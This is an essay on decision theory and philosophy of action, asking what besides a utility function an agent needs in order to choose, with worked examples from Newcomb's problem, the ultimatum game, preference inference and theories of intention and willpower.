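Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and define an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the agents' results for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to 1. Multiplying in this way is equivalent to adding the agents' weighted utilities, because utilities are logarithms. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

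They prove that two members with different probabilities can't both gain if there are only two outcomes, but that all members can gain if there are three or more. Here is an example with equal weights:

| | Field | Hedge | Burrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The other member | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Combined | 0.03125 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 |

Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. If we averaged the probabilities instead, it would fall to −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. They also show that for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member.

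The gain in this example comes from the hedge, which was already both members' favourite. The combined agent chooses it more reliably than either would alone, but a member could do better by always choosing it. So the theorem identifies groups whose members make one another more decisive. It doesn't show how to satisfy members who want different things, like the rabbit's sub-agents.

### What kind of thing an arbitrator is

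The arbitrator in Q-decomposition may be just a name for a combined function. When the sub-agents use Sarsa, the rabbit behaves like a single learner whose reward is the sum of the sub-agents' rewards, so we can describe all its choices without mentioning the two sub-agents or the arbitrator. Harsanyi's theorem allows a similar description of any system that meets his assumptions.

We can't always describe W-learning in this way, because its result can depend on which sub-agent starts in charge. Suppose a creature has sub-agents for food, water and shelter. The food sub-agent loses 3 if the creature obeys the water sub-agent, the water sub-agent loses 9 if it obeys the shelter sub-agent, and there are no other losses. If the water sub-agent starts in charge, the food sub-agent takes over with a weight of 3 and stays, since the others lose nothing when the creature obeys it. If the shelter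 sub-agent starts in charge, the water sub-agent takes over with a weight of 9, and the food sub-agent's 3 isn't enough to displace it. The creature can therefore act differently with the same values. Its arbitrator is a procedure with no ranking of its own. Humphrys deliberately made it as simple as he could, a gate that lets through the suggestion with the highest weight.

Arbi-Q is itself an evaluator. Simpkins and Isbell gave it a reward to represent the "greater good" of the rabbit. This reward need not be related to the modules' rewards, so the modules are more like advisers to Arbi-Q than parties to a compromise.

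*Hierarchical Agency*, a post about AI alignment, asks for a theory in which a group of agents is itself an agent, rather than a different type of thing, such as a contract they voted for. A weighted sum of utility functions meets this requirement because it is also a utility function, and so do the combined probabilities in Lee and colleagues' theory. W-learning in general does not. The requirement makes sense for anyone who wants to apply the same theory to a mind, a company and a country, but a mind might still work like W-learning.

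For a person who acts on a weighted sum of conflicting values, the answer depends on what sets the weights. They might reflect her judgement of how much each value matters, or only how strong her impulses are. She could make the same choices in both cases, but we could try to tell them apart by strengthening one impulse without giving her any new reason to act on it. If her judgement sets the weights, she will give that impulse less weight and choose as before, just as the rabbit would have stayed at the hedge if *w* had dropped to 1/3. If the arbitrator only adds up whatever reaches it, her choice will follow the stronger impulse.

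## What must be added to a utility function before anything is chosen

The rabbit needed an arbitrator because its sub-agents had different utility functions. Even an agent with only one utility function needs more than that function to choose an act, because the function ranks only outcomes. The agent also needs a set of options, beliefs about what each option would lead to, a decision rule that combines those beliefs with the utilities, and a way to work out which option ranks highest under the rule.

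Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, considers renting an Alfa instead of an economy car, in the hope that his university department will pay. He gives the Alfa a utility of 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, and the economy car a utility of 2. If the chance that the department pays is 0.4, the Alfa has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, so he should rent it.

We can change what he should do without changing any of his utilities. He may rank a sports car above both of the others, but that matters only if the garage has one. If the chance that the department pays falls to 0.2, the Alfa is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2, and he should take the economy car. He should also take it if he follows a cautious rule that compares only the worst result of each option, because the Alfa's worst result is −1 and the economy car's is 2.

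He may also fail to work out which option is best. Loui then considers how annoyed his chairman would be about the Alfa, and lowers its utilities to 8 and −4. This brings its expected utility down to 0.8, below that of the economy car. If outcomes include everything that matters to him, the chairman's annoyance was always part of them, and the Alfa's original utilities of 10 and −1 were only rough estimates. But nobody can consider everything. Even twenty independent yes-or-no features give more than a million complete descriptions of the world. Loui suggests adding up the contributions of separate features unless we know of an exception. For example, smoking might contribute −20 and cancer −50, but the two together −60 instead of −70.

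Sometimes an agent can't choose by comparing expected utilities, even with unlimited calculation. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and the result has utility 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. An agent offered two such games can't tell which has the higher expected utility. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that if an agent's utilities have no limit and it considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, then no policy has a defined expected utility. The proof needs some further assumptions, one of which he admits may not be very plausible. Such an agent would have options, beliefs and utilities, but couldn't use the rule of maximizing expected utility to choose.

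### Newcomb's problem

The cautious rule for renting cars is easy to dismiss because it ignores how likely the worst result is. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which two rules that are harder to dismiss lead to different choices, although both maximise expected utility.

A woman can see $1,000 in an open box. Next to it is a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Whichever choice people make, he is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her.

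| | He expected her to take one box | He expected her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. If she takes only the closed box, this is strong evidence that the million is in it. The expected utilities are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

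both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

So she should take one box. Causal decision theory considers only what her act would bring about, and nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. If *q* is her probability that it contains the million, the expected utilities are

one box: 1,000,000*q*

both boxes: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *q* is, so she should take both.

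The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability *p*, the evidential rule favours one box when 1,000,000*p* is more than 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, which means when *p* is above 0.5005. Philosophers disagree about which rule is correct. People who take one box can point out that they usually leave with a million, but those who take both can reply that a friend who saw inside the closed box would always advise taking both.

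Two people can agree about all the facts of the case and still choose differently because they follow different rules. Both can think that the million is 99 per cent likely to be there if she takes one box, and that taking one box wouldn't put it there, but disagree about which of these facts should guide her choice.

A difference in utilities could explain the difference in choices equally well. The person who takes one box might follow the causal rule but value leaving the open box behind at more than $1,000. To test this, we could replace the predictor with one who guesses by tossing a coin. The evidential rule then favours taking both boxes, by 501,000 to 500,000, while someone who likes leaving the open box behind will still leave it. The decision rule is therefore a real addition to the utility function, although we may not be able to tell from a single choice which of the two is responsible.

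### Dividing ten pounds

When each person's best act depends on what the other does, even a decision rule may not settle what to choose. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Suppose Olga must offer Pete a whole number of pounds out of £10, and each cares only about the size of their own share.

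A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Pete will refuse anything below £7. Olga then does best to offer £7 and keep £3, and Pete can't do better than accept. The same reasoning works for any minimum from £0 to £10, so all eleven divisions are possible in equilibrium.

Pete would seem foolish to refuse £1 if Olga offered it. We could therefore require each player to do what is best at every stage, including stages the game never reaches. Pete must then accept any positive offer, and Olga will offer either £1 or nothing, depending on whether he would accept nothing. This requirement is a further assumption about how the players choose, not part of either player's utility function.

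The forum post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* uses the ultimatum game to argue that values are part of how people decide, not just a ranking of outcomes. In real life, people settle on a division by appealing to fairness, which is one of their values. But a utility function is supposed to include all of a person's values already. So either the players in a true ultimatum game have no values left to settle it with, or their utility functions leave something out.

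A reader replied that the difficulty arises because each player's strategy depends on the other's, and that anyone who cares about fairness can include it in the utility function. Suppose Olga and Pete each dislike getting less than the other, so the utility of whoever gets less is their money minus the difference. If Pete gets £4 and Olga £6, his utility is 4 − 2 = 2, so he prefers this to nothing. If he gets £3, his utility is 3 − 4 = −1, so he prefers to refuse. Olga likewise prefers no deal to keeping £3. Including fairness rules out eight of the eleven divisions, but the two can still agree in equilibrium to give Pete £4, £5 or £6, and their utility functions don't determine which.

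The post concludes that agents can act because they always care about something beyond what we have written into their utility functions so far. When another reader worried that this would require an endless series of higher values, the author replied that the series was the solution, not the problem.

But a belief about what other people will do can settle the choice, without any further value. If Olga is confident that people in her town expect equal division and refuse anything less, she will offer £5. She needn't value the custom, just as a driver needn't value the left side of the road to keep to it. A third reader similarly said that the players' ability to predict each other also affects the result. So the post is right that utilities alone don't settle the game, but it doesn't show that the missing part is another value.

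### A utility function for any behaviour

If we can put fairness into a utility function, perhaps we can put everything else in as well. In a draft of *Learning what to value* (2011), a paper about designing very intelligent machines, Daniel Dewey showed how to do this for any agent. We give a history of the agent's actions and observations a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one this agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its utility by doing what it would have done anyway. Dewey concluded that machines that maximise a utility function over such histories have no characteristic behaviour in common, because any agent can count as one.

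For the woman who takes both boxes, the function gives 1 to taking both and 0 to taking one. The causal and evidential rules now agree, because the utility depends only on her act, not on what is in the closed box. The construction also works for people whose choices in Allais's example fit no utility function over prizes, since it ranks histories that include their choices. So it seems that every agent is a utility maximiser and that we never need to add any other kind of decision rule.

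Participants on the forum LessWrong argued about whether a function like this plays any part in a decision. One critic pointed out that a machine built to Dewey's recipe must first run the original agent to find out what that agent would do, then give that act a 1 and select the act with the highest number. The machine has already found the act before the last two steps, so the critic thought they contributed nothing to the decision.

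The defender replied that the last two steps are what make the machine a utility maximiser, and that without them the machine wouldn't be proof that a utility maximiser can behave like any computable agent. He thought the result was useful because it lets us describe all agents in the same form and compare or combine their utility functions. He added that Pythagoras's theorem also follows from definitions, and nobody thinks it useless. The critic compared the function to one that gives every future state of a deterministic universe. Such a function may exist, but we can't use it to predict anything unless we already know what will happen.

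Dewey proved that for any computable agent there is a utility maximiser that behaves in the same way, but this doesn't show that the original agent is built like that maximiser. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is below 18 degrees. We can build Dewey's version by adding a device that gives the thermostat's choice a 1, gives the alternative a 0 and carries out whichever has the higher number. If we swap the numbers, the heating will stay off in a cold room, so they do affect what this machine does. But they only pass on the choice of the original thermostat, which works without them.

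The critic was therefore right that the function doesn't explain the original agent's choices. It describes them, like the utility functions that behaviourists construct, but doesn't make the description any shorter. It also can't help an agent that hasn't yet decided, such as the woman in front of the boxes, because it assigns utility 1 to whatever she does.

A claim that someone maximises a function has content if we specify the function in advance. In the LessWrong discussion *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks*, Mike Bishop asked whether we can describe all behaviour as maximising some function under constraints. Another reader answered that we can, and that this is why we must specify the function first. If we say that a politician maximises her chance of re-election, she can prove us wrong by supporting an unpopular law.

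Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how goal-directed a policy is rather than whether it maximises something. Their measure is the probability of getting the policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random.

Suppose a robot in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other. It has four possible policies: always stay, always move, go to the first room and stay there, or go to the second and stay there. If we pick a policy at random, each has a chance of 1/4. If we instead give each room a random reward and choose the best policy, the robot will go to the better room and stay there. The last two policies then have a chance of 1/2 each, twice their chance under random picking, so they score 2. Always staying and always moving score 0. Xu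 and Rivera also trained a classifier on ten thousand small random worlds to distinguish policies that solved a reward problem from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Random policies stayed more often.

In this example we allowed rewards only for being in a room. If we also allowed rewards for moving, a robot that paced back and forth forever could be maximising its reward. Dewey's construction even allows a separate reward for every act in every history. So whether calling an agent a maximiser is informative depends on which functions we allow.

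### Planner and reward

Vera loses most of her chess games. Her moves would be the same whether she wanted to win and played badly or wanted to lose and played well, though we would normally assume the first. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this kind of ambiguity affects every agent, even if we know everything it would do.

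They describe a person's behaviour by a policy, which gives an action for each situation. A reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, and a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, mistakes and biases. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy, the pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's behaviour when

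*p*(*R*) = π.

Vera's desire to win produces one policy if she plans like a grandmaster and another if she plans like a beginner. A reward function therefore doesn't determine what anyone does until we add a planner, which maps reward functions to policies. The policy doesn't determine the reward function either. For any reward function and any policy, some planner maps one to the other, since a planner can return that policy whatever the reward function is.

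Three pairs are especially easy to construct. Suppose Vera can move her queen or a pawn in some position, and she moves the queen.

| Planner | Reward for the queen move | Reward for the pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: returns Vera's policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs predict that she will move the queen, and we can fill in the rewards for every other position in the same way. The rational planner's rewards have the same form as Dewey's utilities, with 1 for what the agent does and 0 for anything else. The anti-rational planner minimises the opposite rewards, which is the same as maximising the originals. The indifferent planner would make the same moves with any rewards.

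These pairs look contrived, so we might hope to rule them out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any pair that fits Vera's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A short addition therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. We can also construct each pair in the table by making a short addition to the policy, for example "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and pick the highest". The contrived pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

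Simplicity also can't distinguish what Vera wants from its opposite. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) fits her behaviour, (−*p*, −*R*) does too, because reversing the sign twice leaves the reward as it was:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Reversing the signs takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs are about equally complex. The explanation that Vera wants to win and plays badly is no simpler than the explanation that she wants to lose and has a planner with the opposite faults.

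Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the contrived ones, because it must specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like this. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about Allais's example, and the policy alone doesn't determine who is right.

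The measure of complexity depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the correct pair for Vera has the shortest program, so the result holds only for languages in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. This restriction is fair, because we would already have to know which pair was correct to invent the special language.

The result is about what we can learn from behaviour, and it leaves open whether Vera really wants to win. We might find out more by asking her or examining her brain, but we would still have to interpret what we found. The result also doesn't show that a planner is a separate part of her. Mathematically, a planner is only a function from rewards to policies, and it could describe how her whole mind works.

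### What we have to assume

People guess one another's desires all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, and call these "normative assumptions". Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give some examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing; moral values matter more than tastes; and a person's unconscious prejudices shouldn't count among the values we attribute to her. They think a complete list would be too long to write by hand.

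Computer scientists usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors, but even perfect rationality doesn't always let us identify someone's utilities. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which two utility functions fit everything an expert does in one problem. In a new problem, she can choose an even chance of a reward of 0.5 or 1.5, or a 90 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. The first option has an expected utility of 0.8 on both functions. The second has 0.81 on one and 0.72 on the other, so the functions recommend different choices. We could find out which function is hers by watching her choose in the new problem, but watching Vera play more chess won't help, because the rival pairs agree about every move.

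Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens if we assume we know the planner. They simulated people with various biases, whose true reward functions they knew, and had a program infer those functions from behaviour. When the program treated a systematically biased person as rational with random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. With the right model of the bias, it could learn more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

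In one of their examples, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes to go fast, so we can't tell from her driving which she prefers. A short-sighted driver mistakenly starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so her driving reveals her preference. But we can infer this only if we already know that she is short-sighted, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't derive that kind of assumption from behaviour. These experiments therefore show how valuable the right assumption is, but they don't show how to find it.

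*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that reward functions also leave out why people value things. Someone may value one outcome only because they think it will lead to another. Suppose a man drives to the pharmacy every week because he needs medicine. If we assign a positive reward to the trips themselves, we will expect him to keep driving after the pharmacy starts to deliver. To predict that he will stop, we have to separate his desire for the medicine from his belief about how to get it. So our added assumptions must cover a person's beliefs as well as their planner.

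### Deciding how to decide

An agent needs a decision rule and a way of finding the best act, but there are many of each. If the agent has to choose among them, it seems to need another rule for that choice, and then another for choosing that rule.

Loui calls one version "Hamlet's problem", which is how to tell when we have thought enough. Suppose he has worked out that the Alfa is worth 3.4 and the economy car 2, and wonders whether to consider the chairman as well. If there is an even chance that this would lower the Alfa to 0.8, in which case he would gain 1.2 by switching to the economy car, then considering the chairman is worth 0.6 to him on average. He should do it if the time is worth less to him than that. But estimating these numbers also takes time, and he could ask whether that is worthwhile, and so on. If he had to settle every such question first, he would never rent a car.

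His solution is to accept that the highest level of reasoning won't be optimal. We may reason about how to reason when this seems useful, but we don't have to, and "at some level, one has to take one's chances". When we aren't in a hurry, we can also work out good strategies for later deliberation. This seems right, though it means giving up the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility at every level. Loui doubts that the idea makes sense anyway, since we could always take more into account.

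The same problem arises for decision rules. Suppose the woman in Newcomb's problem learns about the predictor a week before he examines her, and can train herself to take only the closed box. Even the causal rule then recommends the training, because it would cause the predictor to expect her to take one box. She can expect 990,000 with the training and 11,000 without it. But if she is still following the causal rule once the boxes are filled, it recommends taking both. So a rule can recommend replacing itself, but she had to use the causal rule to reach that conclusion. Her utility function ranks amounts of money, so it can't rank decision rules until something connects each rule with the money it would bring her.

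The regress stops if an agent can follow a rule without having chosen it. A pocket calculator doesn't choose the rules of addition before it adds, and a child weighs one treat against another before she has any views about how to weigh them. She may later examine and change how she decides, but she will do so with habits of thought that she isn't examining at the time. The same point helps answer Bermúdez's objection that considered preferences require a further preference to decide which of one's attitudes to endorse, since a person may simply endorse one without that further preference.

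Adding a separate part that decides would not stop the regress by itself. If this part chose by evaluating the possible rules, it would need a rule for evaluating them. If it could act without such a rule, the rest of the agent might be able to too, and we would need some other reason to think the separate part exists.

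## Whether deciding is the work of a separate part

Thomas Hobbes thought that no part of a person does the deciding. In *Leviathan* (1651, online at Renascence Editions), he describes deliberation as a series of desires, aversions, hopes and fears about one act. Suppose a man is considering selling his horse. He thinks of the money and wants to sell it, thinks of walking to market and wants to keep it, then thinks of the cost of winter feed and wants to sell it again. The series ends when he acts or concludes that he can't. Hobbes says the will is just the last desire or aversion before the act, and calls it "the act, not the faculty, of willing".

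Animals also have alternating desires and aversions, so Hobbes concludes that they too deliberate and have wills. Medieval philosophers had defined the will as a rational appetite. Hobbes objects that under that definition nobody could act voluntarily against reason, since a voluntary act is one that comes from the will. He also argues that only the last desire can make an act voluntary. If the man's earlier wish to sell made the sale voluntary, his earlier reluctance would also make the same sale involuntary.

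But a desire is the last one only because the deliberation stopped there. If the man had thought for another minute about the journeys he would have to make on foot, he might have kept the horse. So his action depends on when he stops deliberating as well as on what he wants, and Hobbes doesn't explain why people stop when they do.

A simple rule can fill this gap. Suppose every thought in favour of selling adds one to a total, every thought against subtracts one, and the man sells if the total reaches 3 and keeps the horse if it reaches −3. Psychologists use models like this for quick decisions. The threshold is something beyond the man's desires, because with the same desires and a threshold of 1 he would act on his first thought. But it only sets how far the total must move before he acts, and isn't a part of him that looks over his desires and chooses between them.

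### Two identical dates

A hungry man can take one of two identical dates. If each has a utility of 5 to him, his utilities, beliefs and decision rule don't determine which he will take. He will still take one rather than go hungry, so something else must determine which.

The example comes from the medieval philosopher al-Ghazali. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, by which we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. When they don't, we pick. Pettigrew's *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains that picking is common even though perfect duplicates are rare, because often the differences between two things don't matter to us or we don't know what they are.

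People often deal with such cases by adopting a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. A shopper with this rule adopted it because she doesn't care which can she gets, but her choices alone would look the same if she preferred left-hand cans. We could discover her indifference by raising the price of the left-hand can by a penny, since she would then take the other one.

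However, *picking* doesn't require a separate part that decides. *The Concept of Picking* argues that when reasons don't single out one option, the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. For example, a computer program might go through a list of options and keep the first one with the highest utility. If the left-hand date comes first, the program takes that one, and if we reverse the list, it takes the other. The order of the list determines which date the program takes, but it isn't a part that decides. The man's hand may go to the nearer date because of an equally trivial cause.

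Unranked options seem to need more than this. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) is about hard cases, in which each option has reasons in its favour but those reasons don't settle which to choose. The woman who can't rank the landscape against the portrait could toss a coin, but she may feel that this is the wrong way to decide. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people in this position can create a new reason by committing themselves to one option.

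If Chang is right, the woman does something that her existing preferences don't explain, but this doesn't seem to require a separate part of her. If she has a reason to commit herself to the portrait, she could already weigh it with her other reasons. If she has no reason, her commitment begins as an arbitrary pick, though it may affect what she does later.

### Plans that resist second thoughts

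Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* is about what a commitment does after it is made. He argues that an intention is a different state of mind from a desire or a belief. People need intentions because thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and because they have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later actions.

Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The intention means he has to work out how to get to the airport, and his other plans limit the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost. His desires and beliefs settle the choice after his plans have determined which options he compares.

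Plans would be little use to him if he kept reopening them. So he tends not to reconsider an intention, sometimes even when he has learned something that would change his mind if he did. Suppose he has decided to see a play instead of a piano recital, and finds when he arrives that the tickets cost more than he expected. To put numbers on Bratman's case, suppose the play is now worth 8 to him and the recital 10, and changing his plans would take thought and trouble worth 3. He then does better to go in without reconsidering.

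He can't discover this by working it out at the door, because he is trying to avoid that trouble. Bratman thinks people usually rely on habits that determine when they reconsider. If those habits serve someone's desires well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for him not to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have benefited him on this occasion.

This argument is stronger than the argument from picking. The two dates were equally good, but the man at the theatre goes to the play even though he would prefer the recital if he thought about it. Something left over from his earlier deliberation affects what he does now.

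Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replies that what is left over may just be a desire and a belief. On his account, someone intends a result if she desires it, believes that some behaviour would make it more likely in a situation she expects, and would start that behaviour without further reasoning once she believed the situation had arrived. Her motivation equals the strength of the desire multiplied by how much she thinks the behaviour raises the chance of satisfying it.

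Sinhababu says it isn't surprising that people don't constantly reconsider their intentions, because they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He thinks we do need to explain why one intention usually excludes another that conflicts with it, and he explains this by the beliefs people form about what they will do. Someone who believes he will be in the library at noon won't plan to be at a concert then, just as someone who believes he won't be pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. People do occasionally have conflicting intentions, such as to stay at a film until eight and to be at a restaurant at seven, but then their beliefs about the evening are inconsistent too.

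Sinhababu also describes a change of mind that he thinks Bratman's account explains less well. Susie intends to break up with Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. When he does plead, she reconsiders, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu argues that vivid sights and sounds strengthen the desires connected with them. On his view, an intention is as stable as the desire it consists of, so a hungry man who intends to eat three pies may lose that intention after eating one.

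The belief-based explanation seems incomplete. In another of Sinhababu's examples, Tanya changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. Her belief that she will order vodka doesn't stop her from switching, because she holds that belief only while she intends to order vodka. So the belief can explain why she doesn't plan to have both drinks, but not why a person with a firmer intention treats the question as closed. The man at the theatre also has new information that would change his mind, so the general tendency of attitudes to persist doesn't fully explain why he goes in.

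Bratman may therefore be right that intentions are a further kind of mental state, but that wouldn't make deciding the work of a separate part. An intention stores the result of earlier deliberation, much as a diary does, and on Bratman's account habit mostly determines whether the person reconsiders.

### Resolve and willpower

The philosopher Richard Holton does propose a separate part, willpower, which he considers a faculty distinct from desires and intentions. He thinks people use it to keep their resolutions, and that it tires with use like a muscle. Ginet's review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes a resolution as a special sort of intention. Holton thinks temptation often works by changing a person's judgement, and that a resolution can prevent this. A smoker who resolves to give up intends not to smoke, and also intends not to reconsider when the craving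 comes.

Holton drew on experiments by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues. In one, from 1998, hungry students sat in front of chocolate and radishes and then tried to solve puzzles that had no solution. Students told to eat only the radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those allowed the chocolate, so resisting the chocolate seemed to have used something up.

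Later evidence is much less favourable. Twenty-three laboratories tested the same idea in 2016, using a different task and more than 2,000 people, and found an average effect close to zero. IAI's *New Year's resolutions and the myth of self-control* reports research suggesting that the people with the most self-control don't rely on willpower but arrange their lives so that temptations don't arise. Neither finding proves that there is no faculty of willpower, since a faculty might not tire, and people might have one but rarely use it. But the comparison with a muscle was one of the main reasons to believe in such a faculty.

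*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects to the other half of Holton's account, arguing that the intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the intention not to smoke. If a craving can lead a smoker to believe that one cigarette would do no harm, it can also lead her to believe that reconsidering just this once would do no harm.

The second intention can help only if something makes it harder to change than the first. Perhaps the smoker has trained herself to start a conversation whenever she wants a cigarette, so she never gets as far as judging whether to have one. But then a habit protects her resolution, and we don't need willpower to explain why she keeps it.

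### Being pushed by the strongest desire

Some philosophers object that in a picture like Hobbes's the man doesn't do anything. Desires come and go in him, and the last one moves his body. In his 1992 essay "What Happens When Someone Acts?", David Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His friend's remarks provoke him, he replies more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had made him resolve, without noticing, to end the friendship. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused his words, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not he.

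Velleman thinks the agent's role is to consider the motives for acting and to add support to those that give the better reasons. He says that another desire, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays this role in the mind. Suppose the woman with the cake has a desire of strength 6 to eat it and a desire of strength 5 to protect her health. With only these desires, she would eat the cake. If she judges that her health is the better reason, and her desire to act on the better reason has a strength of 3, the desires against eating the cake total 8 and she leaves it.

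This answers the complaint without adding a separate faculty. The woman contributes a motive beyond her particular desires for cake and health, and Hobbes could count that motive as another appetite.

Christine Korsgaard doubts that any desire can fill the role of the agent. When a person notices that she has a desire, she can ask whether to act on it, and from her own point of view she is something over and above her desires that chooses among them. Korsgaard doesn't conclude that the chooser is another part of the mind. She compares a person to a city, whose decisions belong to the whole city rather than to a faction because the citizens reached them by following their constitution. Similarly, an act belongs to the whole person if she acts on a principle that unifies her.

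Korsgaard says in her Locke Lectures, in a passage Sinhababu quotes, that an agent chooses the whole action, including its aim. Kieran Setiya similarly says that when he writes a book, it is up to him whether he does so for satisfaction, ambition or a kind of immortality. This is a problem for anyone who thinks desires explain everything, because we can't choose to have a desire.

Sinhababu replies that people can have desires about which desires to act on. Suppose a writer wants fame more than the pleasure of writing, but strongly wants not to write for fame. This further desire can block any decision she believes comes from her wish for fame. If the pleasure of writing is enough to motivate her by itself, she will then write for pleasure.

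People can't always choose which of their reasons to act on. Suppose the King has proposed to Jane, who is poor. She thinks his wealth and his kindness are both good reasons to marry him, and she badly wants kindness to be her reason. But she knows she would have refused him if he were a commoner, so she can't marry him for his kindness alone. If a separate part of Jane could freely choose which of her reasons to act on, it is hard to see why it couldn't choose his kindness.

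The appeal to desires about desires comes from Harry Frankfurt, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that freedom of action involves acting on a desire with which one identifies. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about other desires is just one more desire. An addict might crave a drug, wish that he didn't, and also wish he could stop fighting the craving. The order of these desires doesn't determine which one he identifies with.

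Watson's objection is good, but it also applies to a separate decider. If that part chose because of something it cared about, we could ask why its concerns should count as the addict's own. If it chose for no reason, it would be picking, like someone who takes the nearer of two dates. Korsgaard's comparison with a constitution avoids this dilemma because a constitution isn't a member of the city.

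### A decider inside the decider

Suppose we explain Ann's choice of Cardiff by saying that a part of her sees that Cardiff has the highest utility and chooses it. This part does everything we wanted to explain about Ann. Philosophers call it a homunculus, or little person, and object that explaining its choice in the same way would require another little person inside it.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett argued that little people are harmless in an explanation as long as each is less capable than the person it helps to explain. We can divide Ann's decision among parts that each do something simpler, and divide those parts again, until we reach parts so simple that a machine could replace them. The objection therefore applies only to a decider that has the same abilities as the whole agent. It doesn't apply to the arbitrator in W-learning, which just picks the suggestion with the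 largest weight.

A selector this simple may not need to be a separate part. Suppose one group of nerve cells favours going left, with an activity of 10, and another favours going right, with an activity of 8. At each step, each group reduces the other's activity by an amount equal to half its own.

| Step | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 2 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

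After two steps only the left group is active, so the animal goes left. Both groups would stay active without the connections between them, but no third group compares the two and selects one.

This seems a better argument against a separate decider than the threat of a regress. Such a part is possible, as long as it is simple, but an agent can manage without one. To find out whether a particular agent has one, we have to look at how it works.

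### What comes apart in brains

In 2008 Antonio Rangel, Colin Camerer and Read Montague divided decision making in the brain into five processes: representing the situation, assigning values to possible actions, selecting an action, evaluating the outcome and learning from it. They offered this as a framework for research and left open whether the brain finishes valuing the actions before it starts to select one. Evidence that injury or training can disturb one process and leave another intact would strengthen the case for the division.

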